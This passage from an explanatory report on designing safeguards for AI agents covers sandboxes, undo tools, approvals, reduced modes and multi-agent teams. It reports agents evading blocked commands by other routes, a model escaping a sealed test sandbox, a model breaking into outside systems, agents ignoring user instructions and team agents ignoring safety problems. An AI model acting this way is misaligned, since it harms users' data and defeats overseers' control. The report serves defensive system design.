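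Sandboxes often get in the way of legitimate work, and this was a factor in 41 of the 290 reports. A sandbox may stop a program's tests from running, for example. Many harnesses then offer to run the command again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. Even a sandbox that stays on can't protect the files inside it, or a key that someone has shared with it. A separate machine with its own copy of the code and invented customer data is usually better, because ordinary tasks work there and nobody has a reason to remove the barrier.

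Someone should also test the sandbox by trying to break out of it. Anthropic advises its partners to have the model attempt to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Even a carefully configured sandbox therefore shouldn't be the only barrier around a capable agent.

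### Previews and undo

In 40 percent of the reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, nobody could fully repair the harm. Repair took substantial effort in another 29 percent and was easy in 31 percent. People are more likely to report disasters than small annoyances, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause permanent damage. Even so, the reports show why an agent's own caution isn't enough. In 68 percent of those that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

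Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It saves the state after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the original files were safe because the user had not yet accepted the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and asked the user fewer questions.

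Eleven tasks are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since 8 out of 11 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 94 percent. The survival of all 11 originals is a more reliable result because it didn't require the agent to notice anything. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't undo a sent email or a command to a remote database.

Database tools need similar protection. Madden writes that Prisma 8 plans changes without a shadow database, so users can't misconfigure one. It has no reset command. It lists the affected tables and columns before an update that would destroy data, and it won't run a planned change on a database that isn't in the expected state. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the design would have prevented the July deletion as the Reddit user described it. Madden acknowledges that an agent with the database password can still bypass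 Prisma by connecting directly.

Before an agent uses a tool, the designer needs to know whether staff can undo its effects, which is hard to judge. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. The draft ratings differed from the tools' built-in labels for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. When a reviewer with AI assistance settled on ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched the draft. The paper's experiments also found that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. For instance, overwriting a file is reversible only if a copy of the old version exists. The payment service should therefore test each undo instead of trusting a label.

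It should also test whether the agent can recover from a fault, and this needs a fair measure. *UndoBench* (2026) counts recovery only on tasks that the agent can complete when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks normally, and 45 of those 60 when the tester adds a fault. Its recovery rate is

45 / 60 = 75 percent.

Dividing by all 100 tasks would give 45 percent, which mixes up poor recovery with a lack of skill at the task.

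Restoring the files after an agent's mistake may not be enough, because the agent's record of the conversation still shows the work as done. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files and the record to the same earlier point, but keeps a note of what the agent tried. Without the note, the agent might repeat the mistake.

### Limits the model can't override

In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction from the user. In 28 of these, the instruction was no longer in the text available to the model, because harnesses shorten the record of a long session. Even a perfectly obedient model couldn't have followed the instruction in those cases.

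Many harnesses therefore try to block dangerous commands, but often in the wrong place. In 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own tools but not the *shell*, the general command line through which an agent can run any program. If the harness refused to open a file, the agent could still print its contents with a shell command. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text without accounting for its effect. There are many ways to delete a file, and blocking the usual command doesn't prevent the others. A command's text can also have an unexpected meaning. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory, and erased that directory.

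*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. This is useful when the first route was inconvenient, but not when the person objected to the whole aim. The limit should therefore sit at a point that every route passes through, like the refund ceilings in the payout program. The payment service's database can also reject all permanent deletions from the agent's account, whatever command the agent uses.

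### Approvals that people will read

People also get into the habit of pressing "yes" without reading when approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

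Wu and colleagues didn't seek a representative sample, and they relied on developers' self-reports. People may understate their own carelessness, so the true share could be higher. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than the others, possibly because heavy users hear about more problems and see more prompts.

This behaviour is understandable given how long approvals take. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes ten seconds, a developer spends 67 minutes a day answering prompts. With 20 agents, answering the prompts would take 22 hours. If only four of an agent's 400 actions are irreversible and the developer reviews only those, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes.

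For the payment service, the division might look like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit its own copy of the code | Yes, from a saved version | Nothing further |
| Release a change to 1 percent of shops | Yes, by rollback | Passing automatic checks |
| Hide a shop's records | Yes, for 30 days | Staying under a limit of ten shops a day |
| Erase records for good | No | A person's approval |
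| Send an order to the bank | Not once the money leaves | A person's approval |
| Send data outside the company | No | A person's approval |

A prompt that shows only the command can mislead even a careful approver. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a command to build a program looks harmless but can copy the user's secret login key if an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components.

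The agent must also be unable to confirm its own actions. Having to type a database's name slows a person down, but an agent can type it immediately. Crane proposes confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or an email. This works only if the agent has no access to the phone or the mailbox.

### A reduced mode

An agent also needs a defined way to do less when something is wrong. When Anthropic's live monitor flags an attempt to escape from a test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For everyday work, the payment service's harness could respond more mildly by withdrawing the agent's permission to change anything while still letting it read files and draft changes for later.

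The designer has to choose the triggers in advance, such as three refused actions in a row, an approver who doesn't answer within 15 minutes, or an unexpected internet connection. Monitor failure should also be a trigger, because otherwise the agent would have the most freedom when nobody was watching it. The harness should make the switch, and only a person should be able to reverse it.

As with payments already under way, the harness should first finish or reverse any step that a sudden stop would leave half done, such as moving a customer's record between databases.

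The agent should also be allowed to stop when it can't complete a task. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic notes that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the target is offline or the task is impossible. The system should therefore accept "this can't be done" as a result and give the agent a simple command for reporting it.

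### Would better models make the limits unnecessary?

Crane expected AI companies to tell him that he should have used a better model, and replied that he had been using the best one on sale. Models have improved since then, so the argument for relying on better ones is stronger than his reply suggests. In Anthropic's simulation of the malicious-package incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the original, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. But if this progress continues, agents may eventually make fewer mistakes than the people who supervise them, and every approval will take time for less benefit.

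The number of mistakes also depends on how much the agents do. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and get one in 1,000 wrong, which is one error a day. A better model then gets only one in 10,000 wrong, and the company trusts it with 100 times as much work:

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 errors a day.

The error rate has fallen tenfold, but the number of errors has risen tenfold because the amount of work has grown a hundredfold. If the work had grown only fivefold, the number of errors would have halved. Nobody knows whether, in general, the amount of work will grow faster than reliability, but agents are easy to copy, and companies have an obvious reason to give more work to a model that performs well.

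The harm an error does depends mainly on the agent's access. If an agent issues a refund command with no shop number, the payout program's ceiling cuts the possible loss from $80 million to $20,000. Without the ceiling, the model would have to make this mistake 4,000 times less often to reduce the average loss as much, and the rare remaining error would still cost $80 million.

Some causes also lie outside the model, such as a token with too much access or an instruction that the harness has removed. A better model may sometimes detect the human mistake and stop. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same transcript. A more capable model can also get around barriers that would have stopped a weaker one, as OpenAI's did.

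A company with better models can reasonably require fewer approvals for actions it can undo. It has little reason to remove ceilings, narrowly scoped access tokens or deletion delays, which add almost no burden on a normal day.

### Teams of agents

Better models don't necessarily form safer teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

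Nobody could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 with two less capable models.

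In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the underlying model behaves alone, or from how the team did on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else because it lay outside their assigned part. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the models. The gap shrank to 4 points, a difference that could be due to chance, after the researchers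 accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fit the news task less well, because these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did a group chat, or telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the score by 32 points over the ordinary team.

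The study used only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts which of them had ignored a problem. Its tasks also required a choice between safety and cost, which many everyday tasks don't. The result is still useful for the payment service, because if eight agents each rewrite one part of the refund program, every part can pass its own review while nobody tests the whole program with a blank shop number.

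A safety lead could try a refund command with no shop number, but the lead's authority gives it broad access, which the rest of the design tries to avoid. The payment service can let the lead change any file in the team's workspace but not the staged releases or refund ceilings. The lead in the study ran the same model as the rest of its team, so it may also miss the same mistakes. An automatic test that sends this command to the finished program would catch the mistake even if every agent had missed it.
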